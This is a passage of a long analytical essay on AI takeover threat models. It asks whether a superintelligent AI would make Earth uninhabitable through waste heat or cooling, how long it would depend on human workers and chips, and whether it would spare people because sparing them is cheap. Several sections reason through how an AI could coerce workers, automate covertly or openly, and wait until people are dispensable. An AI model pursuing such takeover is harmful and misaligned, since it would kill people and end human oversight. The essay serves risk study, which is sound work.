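Machines and people would both be better off on Earth than on Venus, but they wouldn't need exactly the same conditions. Manufacturers commonly rate ordinary chips for use at up to 70 °C, and some chips for cars and military equipment at up to 125 °C. People and their crops need a much narrower range of temperatures.

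Within the range they can tolerate, machines would usually prefer the cold. They have to get rid of heat, which is easier when their surroundings are cooler, and power stations work better too. The greatest possible efficiency of a heat engine is

η = 1 − T_C/T_H

where T_H is the temperature of its heat source and T_C the temperature of its surroundings, both in kelvin. With steam at 800 kelvin, the limit is 64% when the surroundings are at 15 °C and about 59% when they are at 57 °C. A hotter Earth would cost the machines some efficiency but wouldn't stop them working. A much colder one would suit them well.

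Machines with a reason to cool Earth might do it in a way that killed people, such as removing carbon dioxide from the air. In Haqq-Misra and Wolf's simulations, with the Sun as bright as it is now, cutting carbon dioxide from 400 parts per million to 180 lowered the average surface temperature from 15 °C to 4 °C, and cutting it to about 11 lowered the temperature to −8 °C. About 95% of vegetation, including wheat and rice, uses a form of photosynthesis that scientists have usually expected to fail below about 150 parts per million. Cooling the planet with mirrors would be much safer, but an AI would need some reason to care about that safety.

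Air cools machines by carrying heat away, whereas in a vacuum they can lose heat only by radiating it. Air can do this without oxygen, which rusts metal and allows fires to burn. Water is an excellent coolant, and chip factories use large amounts of very pure water, but machines could recycle it in closed systems and would not need living rivers.

If machines got rid of green plants, people would starve long before they ran short of oxygen, because nearly all their food comes from plants or from animals that eat them. Powell writes that oxygen levels would plummet, but the loss would be slow. The atmosphere holds so much oxygen that the decay of all the world's plants and the organic matter in its soils would use up less than 1% of it. Reactions with rock would take millions of years to remove most of the rest.

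### Waste heat

Lovelock's machines would want to protect Earth from the Sun, but they might overheat it themselves. Almost all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. People now use about 20 terawatts (trillion watts) of power, while Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight, 6,000 times as much. The heat from our machines is a tiny part of global warming. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) puts it at about 0.04 watts per square metre of Earth's surface, compared with 2.7 for the greenhouse gases that people have added.

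*Industrial expansion*, the rapid growth of energy use, mining and manufacturing run by AI systems for their own ends, could change this. Six doublings of power use would bring it to about 1% of the sunlight Earth absorbs, and just over three more would bring it to 10%.

Balbi and Lingam estimated the effect on temperature by adding waste heat to the energy balance. If q is the waste heat divided by the sunlight that Earth absorbs, and T₀ is the surface temperature without it, the warming is

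ΔT = T₀ × [(1 + q)^(1/4) − 1]

The table applies this formula to a planet at 15 °C, or 288 kelvin, starting from today's 20 terawatts. It leaves out *feedbacks*, such as extra water vapour and melting ice, which would add to the warming.

| Waste heat as a share of absorbed sunlight | Warming before feedbacks | Doublings needed | If power use doubles every 30 years | If it doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
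| 1% | 0.7 °C | 5.9 | about 180 years | about 6 years |
| 8.6% | 6 °C | 9.0 | about 270 years | about 9 years |
| 10% | 7 °C | 9.2 | about 280 years | just over 9 years |
| 18% | 12 °C | 10.1 | about 300 years | about 10 years |
| 72% | 42 °C | 12.1 | about 360 years | about 12 years |

Balbi and Lingam took three levels of warming from earlier research as thresholds for habitability. Rapid warming of about 6 °C might cause a worldwide collapse of biodiversity. With 12 °C of warming, heat stress could make large parts of the planet uninhabitable for people and other placental mammals. With about 42 °C, Earth could begin to lose its oceans to space. They concluded that if energy use keeps growing by about 1% a year, a planet like Earth can become uninhabitable less than 1,000 years after the growth starts.

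This conclusion doesn't depend much on how wasteful the machines are. If they somehow produced only a tenth as much heat, they would reach the same temperature after 3.3 more doublings of their power use. That would take about a century if power use doubled every 30 years, but little more than three years if it doubled every year.

Feedbacks could bring the thresholds closer. In Haqq-Misra and Wolf's simulations, if carbon dioxide stays at today's level, a Sun 9.1% brighter warms the surface by about 13 °C, about twice what the simple formula predicts. The Sun will take about a billion years to brighten that much. Machines that doubled their power use every year would produce as much extra heat in about nine years, although the oceans would delay some of the warming.

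How long people would have to respond depends on how fast energy use grows. Since the start of the industrial era, it has grown by about 2% a year, doubling roughly every 35 years. At that rate, people would have centuries to notice the problem and deal with it. Doubling every year would require machines that could build more machines and power stations at a rate no national economy has ever approached. That may be impossible, but if it is possible, an AI could make Earth uninhabitable within about a decade without deciding to kill anyone.

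All this assumes the energy comes from sources such as nuclear reactors or fossil fuels, which release heat from energy that would otherwise have stayed in the fuel. Solar panels on the ground use sunlight that would have reached Earth anyway, so they add heat only if they are darker than what they cover. Balbi and Lingam calculate that perfectly black panels on a planet with an albedo of 0.3 would add 0.3 watts of heat for every watt of sunlight they collected. Covering the whole planet with such panels would warm it by about 27 °C before feedbacks.

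Solar panels would compete with plants for sunlight. If the panels turn a fifth of the light that falls on them into electricity, producing 1,200 terawatts would take about 32 million square kilometres of them, slightly more than the area of Africa. Doubling that output three times would require nearly twice all the land on Earth. So an AI that relied on ground-level solar power would probably take people's farmland before it made the planet too hot for them.

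Balbi and Lingam suggest that a technological species could avoid this by stopping its growth, moving its heavy industry into space or reducing the sunlight reaching its planet. Mirrors could offset waste heat just as they could offset a brighter Sun. If waste heat reached 10% of absorbed sunlight, raising the planet's albedo from 0.30 to 0.37 would balance it. Each of these measures would require the AI to give something up, so it would need a reason to take them.

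Lovelock would say that the machines have such a reason, since the heat would endanger them too. But they could tolerate much more heat than people can. By the same simple formula, Earth would reach his limit of 47 °C after 11.6 doublings, whereas it would reach the thresholds for a collapse of biodiversity and for severe heat stress after 9 and 10. Machines that acted only to save themselves could therefore let people die while Earth was still a doubling or two below the machines' own limit.

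His limit may also be too low. Balbi and Lingam estimate that a planet begins to lose its oceans at roughly 47 to 67 °C, and his limit is at the bottom of that range. The loss would also be slow. One of Haqq-Misra and Wolf's simulations settled at an average of 75 °C, and they estimate that the oceans would then take about three billion years to disappear. Some machines might function quite well on a planet like that.

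### Would machines drift towards a lethal planet?

An AI could notice the danger from waste heat and choose to limit the heat. The AI safety organiser Remmelt Ellen and the philosopher Forrest Landry argue that even this would not save us in the long run. They call their argument *substrate-needs convergence*, where a substrate is the material something is made of. Lovelock thought machines would at first preserve the conditions that carbon-based life needs, but Ellen and Landry think self-maintaining machines would inevitably destroy those conditions, whatever goals their designers gave them.

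The argument is about *self-sufficient AI*, meaning AI with enough machines and infrastructure to maintain and multiply itself without human work. Such an AI would have a huge number of parts that eventually wear out, and it would need mines, chemical plants and factories to replace them. The parts and their software would change over time, and some versions would happen to affect their surroundings in ways that led to more copies of themselves. Those versions would become more common through *selection*, the process by which variants that are copied or kept more often spread, whether or not anyone intends it.

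Hardware and human bodies need very different conditions. Our bodies depend on continuous chemical reactions at a fairly steady temperature. Chips work because their materials barely react under ordinary conditions, and making chips takes extreme heat and toxic chemicals. Ellen and Landry conclude that selection would gradually push the whole environment towards conditions that help make and maintain hardware, and that these conditions would be fatal to people.

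Unlike instrumental convergence, Ellen and Landry's argument doesn't require any AI to plan the change or even be aware of it. They think a well-meaning AI couldn't stop it either, because no control system could detect every effect that so many parts have on the world. Any attempt to remove the harmful variants would miss the undetected ones, which would then spread. Landry estimates that the process would wipe out whole ecosystems in less than 500 years. He expects it to be much faster than biological evolution because machines can copy software almost instantly and replace hardware in days or months.

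Critics have objected that the machines could use the rest of the solar system, so nothing would force them to turn Earth into one big foundry. Ellen and Landry could answer that, even so, some machines would stay on Earth, and through selection those that spread most successfully there would become the most common.

A better objection is that the machines could prevent the variation that selection depends on. Computers can check software against a master copy and reject any copy that contains an error, which living things can't do with their genes. An AI could inspect new hardware in a similar way. Ellen and Landry reply that even perfectly copied parts can interact in harmful ways. That is plausible, but an unforeseen effect only matters to selection if it leads to more copies of the parts that caused it. If a central AI decided what to build, it could prevent that.

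Another weakness in the argument is that hardware does not need every condition it can tolerate. Chips already work in ordinary air at 15 °C. A factory that needs intense heat or dust-free air can create those conditions indoors, so it gains little from changing the climate outside. The more conditions a machine can tolerate, the less selection would favour machines that alter the planet.

The fatal changes would not be hard to detect either. Ellen argues that focusing on temperature and pressure, which an AI could measure and control, is misleading because countless subtler conditions also matter. But anything capable of killing every person would show up in harvests, air, water or people's health long before everyone was dead. An AI that wanted to keep people alive would have time to respond, unless the machines causing the harm had already become too powerful to stop.

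Ellen and Landry are right that a large machine economy would have side effects, such as waste heat, and that machines wouldn't automatically limit those that do them no harm. But they have not shown that control is impossible. Their argument is much more convincing for an AI that doesn't care about people, or for many competing AIs, than for a single AI that is trying to keep Earth habitable.

### A biosphere without people

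Even if Lovelock is right that machines would need the biosphere, they might not need us. In the BBC Science Focus interview, he said that plants have to stay because something must turn sunlight into energy and food, but that people contribute "more on the intelligence level than the metabolic level". But he expected the machines to be millions of times more intelligent than us, so it is hard to see what our intelligence would add. The London Review of Books' reviewer likewise doubts that Gaia needs people to control the climate, and wonders whether nostalgia would lead the machines to keep us.

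Earth's history supports this doubt. Life consisted of microbes for most of the past four billion years, and people appeared only a few hundred thousand years ago. Life may also be microbial at the end. *Swansong Biospheres II* (2013) describes how larger plants die out as the Sun brightens, until only microbes remain, with single-celled organisms that live without oxygen doing best. Earth would still be a living planet, but no person could survive on it unaided.

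People may even threaten the living planet that Lovelock's machines would want to protect. We burn fossil fuels and cut down forests, and in his view overheating is the greatest danger to life on Earth. He once believed that Gaia would "simply flick us aside as an annoying and destructive species", though he later changed his mind. A machine that valued a cool planet for its own safety might conclude that the planet would be easier to manage with far fewer people, or none. It could instead stop us burning fossil fuels, which would solve most of the problem without killing anyone, but its need for a biosphere gives it no reason to prefer that solution.

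Lovelock wrote that the machines might find us interesting enough to exhibit collections of live humans, much as Kew Gardens in London exhibits plants. This would not be extinction, but a collection could be very small, and the people in it would have no say in what happened to them. A machine that wanted only a stable climate would not need even that many people, unless they could still do work that it could not.

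## How long would AI depend on human labour?

Today's AI systems depend more directly on people than on the biosphere. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, argues that if an AI killed everyone in a world like ours, it would probably also destroy itself.

AI Impacts points out that both sides can lose a conflict. It was replying to Yudkowsky, who wrote that losing a conflict with a very powerful AI would be at least as deadly as if "everybody on the face of the Earth suddenly falls over dead". With nobody to run the power stations or replace broken parts, the electricity would fail and the data centres would shut down. Even with electricity, the AI would soon need new chips. The graphics processors (GPUs) that run most AI last about five to seven years, and their supply chain is one of the most complicated in the world. Each step depends on a few companies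 in different places. Much of the knowledge is unwritten and held by engineers who learned it on the job, and other organisations have found it hard to copy.

A superintelligence might work out how to do all this by itself, but AI Impacts argues that it couldn't be confident of succeeding until it had tried. Robots with hands as good as ours wouldn't be enough, because most people have good hands and would still find these jobs hard to learn. An AI that killed everyone before testing its ability to do them would be risking its own future.

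An AI could test those skills first. AI Impacts thinks people would notice, since an AI making semiconductors or running its own power grid is much easier to detect than one lying about its goals. But this assumes that the AI would have to practise in secret. Companies have commercial reasons to automate mines, power stations and chip factories, so an AI might practise openly at its owners' expense.

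The AI could also force or persuade skilled workers to help until it no longer needed them. AI Impacts considers this possible but difficult, because the AI would need cooperation from all the relevant people around the world, not just a small group it had picked.

Finally, the AI might not care whether it survived. AI Impacts answers that an AI without long-term goals would have less reason to seize resources, and therefore less reason to kill everyone. This is a good answer to the standard argument from instrumental convergence, but it doesn't rule out extinction. AI Impacts acknowledges that some people kill others and then themselves. An AI could also overestimate its ability to manage without humans.

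A reader commented that the post exaggerates the AI's difficulties because it never treats them as problems the AI would try to solve. The reader agreed that an AI would need people for some time, but thought the interesting question was how long.

### How long would the chips last?

Suppose AI chips last six years on average, and a working chip is equally likely to fail at any time, however old it is. If nobody makes any more, the share still working after t years is

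S(t) = e^(−t/6)

Half of today's chips would stop working within about four years, and four-fifths within ten. An AI that needed most of them would therefore need working chip factories within a few years of killing everyone.

An AI that needed only a small part of the stock of chips would have longer before too few still worked. How much longer depends on how chips fail. The right-hand column below assumes that they wear out with age, and that most fail when they are between 4.5 and 7.5 years old.

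| Share of the chips the AI needs | Time it has if failures are random | Time it has if chips wear out with age |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.2 years | 6.0 years |
| 20% | 9.7 years | 7.3 years |
| 10% | 13.8 years | 7.9 years |
| 1% | 27.6 years | 9.5 years |

The AI could extend these times. If it needed only one chip in a hundred, it could switch off the others and keep them as spares. If its software became twice as efficient every four years or so, it could run as many copies as before on the remaining chips, for as long as it kept finding improvements. It would also need much less electricity, and a single data centre with its own solar panels and batteries might keep running long after the national grid had failed.

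A small AI might therefore keep running without people for decades, but it would eventually fail unless it also had robots that could restart the mines and factories and repair one another.

### Self-sufficient AI

The alternative is for the AI to wait until it can do without people. In *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR proposed this point as a milestone for forecasters. By her test, a population of AI systems is self-sufficient if it could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely, using the machines it already had, after every human suddenly dropped dead.

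At first the AIs would only have to keep their machines running. To keep growing, they would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build new data centres and power stations. They would also have to find new materials when old ones ran short, and cope with the heat and pollution from their own industry and with disasters such as geomagnetic storms.

Cotra notes that an AI capable of running the whole industry could still fail the test if people had never put it in charge of the power stations or built enough robots. She doesn't expect this to last long, because companies would race to automate as soon as they could.

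In another post in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra sets out three thresholds that apply to any industry, including AI production, which she defines as everything that goes into making and running AI systems. Y is the industry's output with both people and AI, H is its output if the AI disappeared, and A is its output if the people disappeared.

- *Adequacy* is when A first rises above zero, so that machines can make some progress alone, however slowly.
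- *Parity* is when A first exceeds H, so that losing the people would do less damage than losing the AI.
- *Supremacy* is when A first exceeds Y, so that removing people would raise output.

Farming has not reached even adequacy. Harvests would probably fall by well over 90% without modern machines, but there would be no harvests at all without people. Chess has reached supremacy, because a person who joins a computer's team can only slow it down.

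Adequacy is the threshold that matters most for the claim that killing everyone would be suicide for an AI. If chips last six years on average, about a sixth of them fail every year. If factories without people could replace only some of these, the stock of chips would shrink until it matched six years' output and then stay at that size. An AI could therefore survive at a smaller size once the automated industry could also repair itself. Between adequacy and supremacy, killing everyone would still reduce output, so the AI would have to weigh the value of people's work against the danger that they might switch it off or build a rival.

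Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* gives Cotra's median date for parity in AI production as mid-2032, and its own median as late 2034 for a similar milestone that also covers winning wars. Cotra expects AI to take over AI research first. The resulting systems could then learn physical jobs from far less data than today's systems need, and the main remaining task would be building enough robots. She thinks that by the time of supremacy, every country would rely on a fully automated military and AI could easily take over the world.

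### Ten years or fifty?

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10–20%. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, they disagree mostly about how quickly machines will become good at physical work.

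Six years ago, Lee visited a university where small wheeled robots delivered lunches so well that he expected to see them everywhere soon, but he still doesn't. Waymo's self-driving software could handle 99% of situations a decade ago, but it was very hard to predict how long the remaining 1% would take. After somebody builds a robot that can do everything a person can, Lee expects it will take another 10 to 20 years to produce between 100 million and a billion that are cheap and easy to repair.

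He doubts that robots' bodies are good enough yet, especially their hands. A human hand is full of touch sensors and can pick something up without crushing it. Cotra suspects that robots' brains are the bigger problem, as she thinks they were for self-driving cars. Some evidence now supports her. According to Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming*, the best robot hands match or surpass the dexterity of human ones. OpenAI's Astra, a language model not designed for physical work, can teach itself to paint the Golden Gate Bridge with a robotic arm.

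The robots that go into factories are less impressive. In 潮新闻's *人形机器人进厂，效率只有人工3成？* (2026), the head of a Chinese sewing-equipment company put his humanoid robot at 20–30% of a person's efficiency. It needed different hands for different jobs and took ten seconds to lift a piece of cloth onto a table. But at 30% of a person's speed, a robot running day and night would do nearly as much as someone working an eight-hour shift.

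But it would have to keep running, and Lee's case is stronger here. A human body can work for decades, whereas a robot that has to go back to the factory every week isn't worth buying. Centrum.cz's *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi* describes a humanoid that loaded 90,000 metal parts over eleven months at a BMW plant in the United States. It ran for about 1,250 hours, less than a full-time employee would have worked, and did the same job throughout. Humanoids slow down or stop when a part or its position changes. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* describes a Chinese car-parts workshop where about a dozen robots had run for only about 1,000 hours after a year. They needed 35 to 40 seconds for a task that takes a skilled worker about 15.

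Manufacturers report better results. The Chinese company AGIBOT claims that eight of its robots worked without a break on a tablet production line from 23 to 28 June 2026, as Dünya's *İnsansı robotlarda yeni dönem başlıyor! 2027'de fabrikalara toplu giriş yapacaklar* reports. An AI that had killed everyone would need robots that last for years or can repair one another.

AI would also need to know how to run the chip factories. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left only their machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories, because so much depends on things that only particular workers know, such as the settings that stop a machine from going wrong. If chips failed at random as in the example above, less than 4% would still be working after twenty years.

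Cotra replies that companies will already have trained AI to do this work because it is profitable, and that a more intelligent AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Trial and error would be dangerous for an AI whose chips were running out, but an AI that waited to kill the engineers could learn from them first. Their unwritten knowledge is a good reason for an AI not to kill them early, but a much weaker reason to keep them alive once it has spent years watching them work.

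Lee is less sure that automating everything would be profitable. He suspects that chip factories have already automated most of their routine work, so replacing the remaining staff would save some wages without producing many more chips. Cotra thinks the profit would come from building more factories. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, isn't expanding fast enough to meet the demand she expects. She expects general-purpose robots to do the work in mines and at minor suppliers, which companies have less incentive to automate separately.

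According to Centrum.cz, nobody has publicly shown that a humanoid robot on a car assembly line earns back its cost. PYMNTS's *Humanoid Robot Makers Track Output but Not Payback* notes that the industry has measured its progress by machines shipped, tasks demonstrated and hours logged.

### How many people would it need?

Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on the work of tens of millions of people. She can imagine the number falling to a few thousand, with millions of robots doing nearly everything. The remaining people would wear cameras and earpieces so that the AI could tell them what to do, and they wouldn't need special expertise.

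Lee agrees that something like this could be possible a decade or more before full self-sufficiency, but he thinks it would take far more than a few thousand people. Even if robots did 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, somebody would have to be there to do the other 1%. The same goes for forests, telephone poles and the crawl spaces under buildings. He isn't sure whether the number needed would be in the millions, the tens of millions or the hundreds of millions.

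A job that is almost fully automated can still need many workers. Chip.pl's *45 humanoidalnych robotów dostało pracę na poczcie* (2026) describes 45 robots that prepare small parcels for sorting at a Chinese postal centre in Hangzhou. Output in the trials rose from 500–600 parcels an hour in April 2026 to as many as 1,200. How often workers have to step in is unknown, but if 5% of parcels needed help at the higher speed, someone would have to step in once a minute.

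The number of people to replace also determines how many robots an AI would need. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimated that the world made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that production was doubling every six months. They warned against relying on this trend because it started from almost nothing and most buyers wanted the robots for research or marketing. The trend has continued so far, with shipments rising from 5,100 in the first half of 2025 to about 19,100 in the first half of 2026 (An ninh Thủ đô, *Trung Quốc chiếm hơn 97% lượng robot hình người xuất xưởng*), though few of these robots do economically valuable work.

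Denain and Rivière then asked what would happen if robots suddenly became so useful at the end of 2027 that demand for them was almost unlimited. New factories would take six to nine months to build in China and usually at least two years in the West. The world also makes only enough precision gearboxes for about 500,000 humanoids a year. Even so, they thought production could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030, and that 5 to 10 million was plausible.

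At 10 million a year, it would take three years to build 30 million robots and a century to build a billion. If an AI needs to replace only tens of millions of workers, Cotra's ten years looks possible, provided that robots become capable enough soon. If it needs a billion robots, production would have to grow much further. That might happen because robots could build other robots, an effect Denain and Rivière deliberately left out.

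Cotra also thinks a superintelligence might avoid the need for ordinary robots by directing laboratory research that led to tiny, partly biological machines able to copy themselves. The number of gearboxes would then hardly matter. Lee accepts that a sufficiently intelligent AI would probably find some such technology, but thinks it could take decades to develop. This route is the most speculative part of the case for short timelines, and progress in factories is weak evidence of how likely it is.

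### Whom would dependence protect?

Some people draw a more hopeful conclusion from AI's need for workers. They see a possible case of *mutualism*, a relationship between two species that benefits both. Farmers have good reason to protect the bees that pollinate their crops, and an AI might look after people for the same reason. *Instrumental Convergence and human extinction*, an online essay, argues that an AI that depended on people would try to prevent nuclear war and dangerous research on viruses. It compares people to cows, pigs and chickens, which no longer have to find their own food because humans raise them to eat.

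One objection is that mutualism lasts only while each side is useful to the other. Commenters on the essay pointed out that an AI might no longer need people once robots could repair it. One of them thought farm animals were a grim model in any case. Egg producers kill male chicks soon after hatching because they will never lay eggs, and an AI might treat people who couldn't help maintain it the same way.

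Defenders of mutualism also suggest that an AI would keep people in case they became useful later. That is a reason to keep some people, but hardly eight billion. Even a workforce of 80 million would be only about 1% of humanity. Those workers would need others to grow their food and treat their illnesses, and would need to have children if the AI depended on them for several decades, but most people would still have no part in keeping the AI running.

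People whose work AI did not need might be safe for a while, because it is hard to kill most people without also killing the workers it did need. A pandemic or a nuclear war would also kill engineers at chip factories. An AI could vaccinate the workers it needed against a pandemic, but it would have to reach all of them, in many countries, without anyone working out why.

Cotra thinks AI systems could take over the world and keep control of it while still relying on people for important physical work. They might also become self-sufficient partly by manipulating or coercing people. If AI needed tens of millions of workers, those workers could resist by striking or sabotaging the machines. If it needed only a few thousand, it might get the work done through threats, bribes and a small number of willing helpers. Cotra would therefore like researchers to work out how many people AI depends on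 and to track the number as it falls.

She forecasts that this protection will probably be gone by 2036, while Lee's median estimate is about 2076. Five years seems too short because today's robots are so slow and unreliable, but they are improving too quickly for anyone to count on fifty. In either case, an AI with long-term goals could wait until it no longer needed people alive to work for it, especially if companies were already automating the remaining jobs.

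## Would AI let people live because it costs so little?

Suppose an AI has taken over the world and has enough robots to run its mines, factories and power stations. It can also control the climate without forests or plankton, so it needs neither people nor the biosphere. Paul Christiano thinks that sparing eight billion people would take so few of the AI's resources that even a very slight preference for doing so could be enough for it to let them live.

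In his reply to Soares under *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano complained that Soares had given reasons for an AI to kill people but never said how much it would gain. He guessed that killing everyone would add between a trillionth and a billionth to the AI's resources. With so little to gain, he argued, even a slight preference for people to live or die would decide whether the AI killed them.

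A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year. Christiano pointed out that people would willingly spend far more than that on things like protecting the environment or honouring gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

### What would the AI have to give up?

The cost in sunlight is the easiest to calculate. By the time the Sun's light reaches Earth, it has spread out over a sphere of area 4πd², where d is Earth's distance from the Sun. Earth blocks a disc of area πR², where R is Earth's radius. The share of the Sun's output that reaches Earth is therefore

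πR² / 4πd² = R² / 4d²

Earth has a radius of 6,400 kilometres and is 150 million kilometres from the Sun, so it receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output. An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors could leave Earth its usual sunlight and keep more than 99.9999999% of that output.

People's bodies need far less than that. *If Anyone Builds It*, the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, estimates about 100 watts per person in *To a powerful AI, wouldn’t preserving humans be a negligible expense?* That is 800 gigawatts for everyone, or less than one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Even if food were grown indoors and only 1% of the energy ended up in it, feeding everyone would take 80 terawatts, about four times the power people use today.

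To leave Earth its sunlight, the AI would have to keep a gap in the collectors lined up with the planet and aim their heat elsewhere. According to the supplement, collectors closer to the Sun than Earth would have to orbit faster, so a gap would not naturally keep pace with the planet. If the collectors gave off heat evenly in all directions, Earth would receive about as much energy from them, as infrared radiation, as it now receives from the Sun. Adding sunlight through a gap would roughly double the total and warm Earth by more than 50 °C.

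The delay from keeping people alive would probably matter more to the AI than the lost sunlight. Rapid industrial expansion could kill people through waste heat, among other things. To spare them, the AI would have to slow down or move its industry off the planet. Christiano guessed that keeping Earth habitable would delay the AI by closer to a month than a year. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research similarly estimated that the delay would probably be under a month and very likely under a year.

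A month's delay matters to an AI that wants to spread through the universe because the universe is expanding, which puts distant galaxies permanently out of reach. But this happens slowly. If everything the AI could reach disappeared at a steady rate over ten billion years, it would lose one part in 120 billion by waiting a month. Greenblatt likewise thinks the loss would be well under a billionth.

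### A low price is not a reason to pay

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky replied to a cruder version of the argument, in which some enthusiasts for rapid AI development claimed that superintelligences would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. He compared this to expecting money from Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire. Arnault had $170 billion, and a fraction of that equal to Earth's share of the Sun's light would be $77, which he could easily afford to send you but won't.

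The book's supplement makes the same point with an analogy. You could easily keep a pile of forty-one stones in your house, but you probably don't. Similarly, an AI would use 800 gigawatts for people only if it preferred that to every other use of the power.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the size of the solar system would protect us by itself. It doesn't refute Christiano, who never said an AI would spare people for no reason. Yudkowsky accepts that Arnault could spend $77 on a cookie if he wanted to, but says almost everything depends on whether he wants to. Both sides think a completely indifferent AI could kill everyone, but they disagree about how likely an AI is to be completely indifferent.

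Soares thinks that making a superintelligence care even a tiny bit about people is almost as hard as giving it the right goals in full. Christiano finds this wildly overconfident. He could accept an estimate of 50% for the chance that an AI would care a little, but not one as low as 10%. He still thinks an AI takeover would have about a 50% chance of killing billions of people.

### How slight could the preference be?

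Suppose V is the value to the AI of using everything it can reach for its other goals, and c is the share of those resources that sparing people would cost. Let h be the value it places on their survival. If every unit of resources is equally useful to it, the AI will spare people when

h > cV

Christiano argues that c is tiny, but a reader commenting on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* objected that V could be enormous. Even if saving Earth meant giving up only one galaxy in a billion, that galaxy would contain about a hundred billion stars. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents would spend all their fruit money on peaches, rather than 1% of it on apples, unless they wanted variety.

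Another reader imagined an AI that values each human life at one unit and each star at 1,000, so it would give up at most eight million stars to save eight billion people. If it could reach a billion galaxies of a hundred billion stars each, then a trillionth of the total, Christiano's lowest figure for sparing humanity, would be 100 million stars. This AI would let everyone die rather than give up that many.

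Greenblatt replied that he defines slight caring as being willing to use a billionth or a trillionth of one's resources, however large they are. He thinks this kind of caring is fairly natural, because people don't judge everything by how much value the universe ends up containing. Even someone with fairly utilitarian views probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy.

He is right about people, but his reply also shows that only some kinds of weak preference would save us. A weak rule against killing could, and so could a weak habit of setting aside a small share of one's resources for others. An AI that simply added up value would spare us only if it cared about us a great deal by ordinary standards.

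### Where could a motive come from?

The most obvious source of concern for people is training. An AI might keep some of this concern if it learned from human writing and developers rewarded it for being considerate. Christiano expects AIs to have messy preferences, as people do, and thinks there are many ways they could end up caring a little about the civilisation that created them.

*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, in the book's supplement, gives two replies. First, people's readiness to care about almost anything they come across may be a quirk of our tribal ancestry, which AIs would not share. Second, an AI's preferences would distort one another. An AI might grant every human wish until somebody wished for the end of humanity, or it might count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematode worms, the most numerous animals.

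The way humans conserve other species is an uncomfortable precedent. *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, another page of the supplement, points out that people campaign for pandas while less appealing species die out unnoticed. Many of us would also change nature if we could, such as by stopping screwworm larvae from eating animals alive. An AI with a similar urge might preserve people but remove their loneliness or their music.

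Most of these examples give more reason to doubt that the future would be good than to doubt that people would survive, since people without music would still be alive. The argument for extinction is stronger if the AI wants something only roughly like us. Soares thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something resembling humans, but he expects it would build an improved imitation and get rid of the actual humans.

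A reader of his post suggested a motive that would rule this out. AIs trained on human culture might learn to respect the boundaries of anyone who already exists. Such an AI wouldn't try to create people if there were none, but it would leave existing people alone. Doing so would take few resources and wouldn't require a detailed theory of what makes human lives go well. This is probably the most promising version of slight kindness, although nobody can yet tell whether a system that respects boundaries in a chat would still do so if it ruled the world.

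Curiosity is a weaker reason for an AI to keep people alive. The supplement argues in *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?* that a superintelligence could do science without feeling anything like curiosity. If it did find minds fascinating, it could build ones far more interesting than ours, or it might be satisfied with a detailed record of our brains.

A better reason to keep the originals is that an AI can't be sure what it will want to know later. In a letter to future AIs, Chakrabarti (2025) argues that people are valuable evidence of how evolved, intelligent species behave, which could be useful if the AI ever met another such species. Keeping the biosphere might also take fewer resources than destroying it and having to recreate it. But this argument gets weaker as the AI learns more.

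#### Bargains with people

People might also survive by offering AI something in trade. Economists have known for two centuries that trade can benefit both sides even if one of them is better at everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia can make 30 hot dogs and 30 buns in 26 hours, while Sylvania needs 50 hours. If Freedonia makes extra buns and swaps 30 of them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, both countries end up with the same food as before, but Freedonia works only 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

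The example compares trading with leaving each other alone, but not with taking Sylvania's land. Horses could still do useful work after the invention of the car, but often not enough to pay for their hay. Yudkowsky thinks a superintelligence would likewise get more out of Earth's sunlight by using it directly than by letting us have it and buying whatever we made.

People could instead threaten to fight. An AI with no other reason to spare them might then offer a settlement, but it would give up no more than it would lose by fighting and winning. Before a takeover, it could lose a lot, because people could still destroy data centres or switch it off. Afterwards, it would lose almost nothing. People would therefore do better to bargain before a takeover, while they still have something to withhold, but the deal would protect them afterwards only if the AI still had a reason to honour it.

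#### Trade with distant or hypothetical agents

An AI might also spare people because others, such as aliens it expects to meet, would reward it for doing so. In *acausal trade*, the reward comes from agents it can never contact. Each side works out what the other would want and provides it, expecting the other to reason the same way.

Greenblatt takes this seriously because sparing people takes so few resources that only a tiny fraction of such agents would need to care about us. *Warning aliens about the dangerous AI we might create* proposes sending a message into space to ask aliens to favour any AI that has treated its creators well. Chakrabarti adds that an AI might suspect it was in a simulation designed to test whether it would kill people.

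Soares says that one version of the argument, in which agents cooperate because they reason alike, has always looked like "mumbojumbo" to him. He finds it more plausible that an AI would store people's brain states and sell them to aliens. The supplement calls something like this the most plausible way for people to live on, though they would be digital copies in an alien zoo. The whole argument depends on guesses about what other beings would pay for, and there is no evidence that those beings exist. It may slightly raise the chance that an AI would keep something of us, but it is a poor reason to expect an AI to keep us alive.

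### When would cheapness fail?

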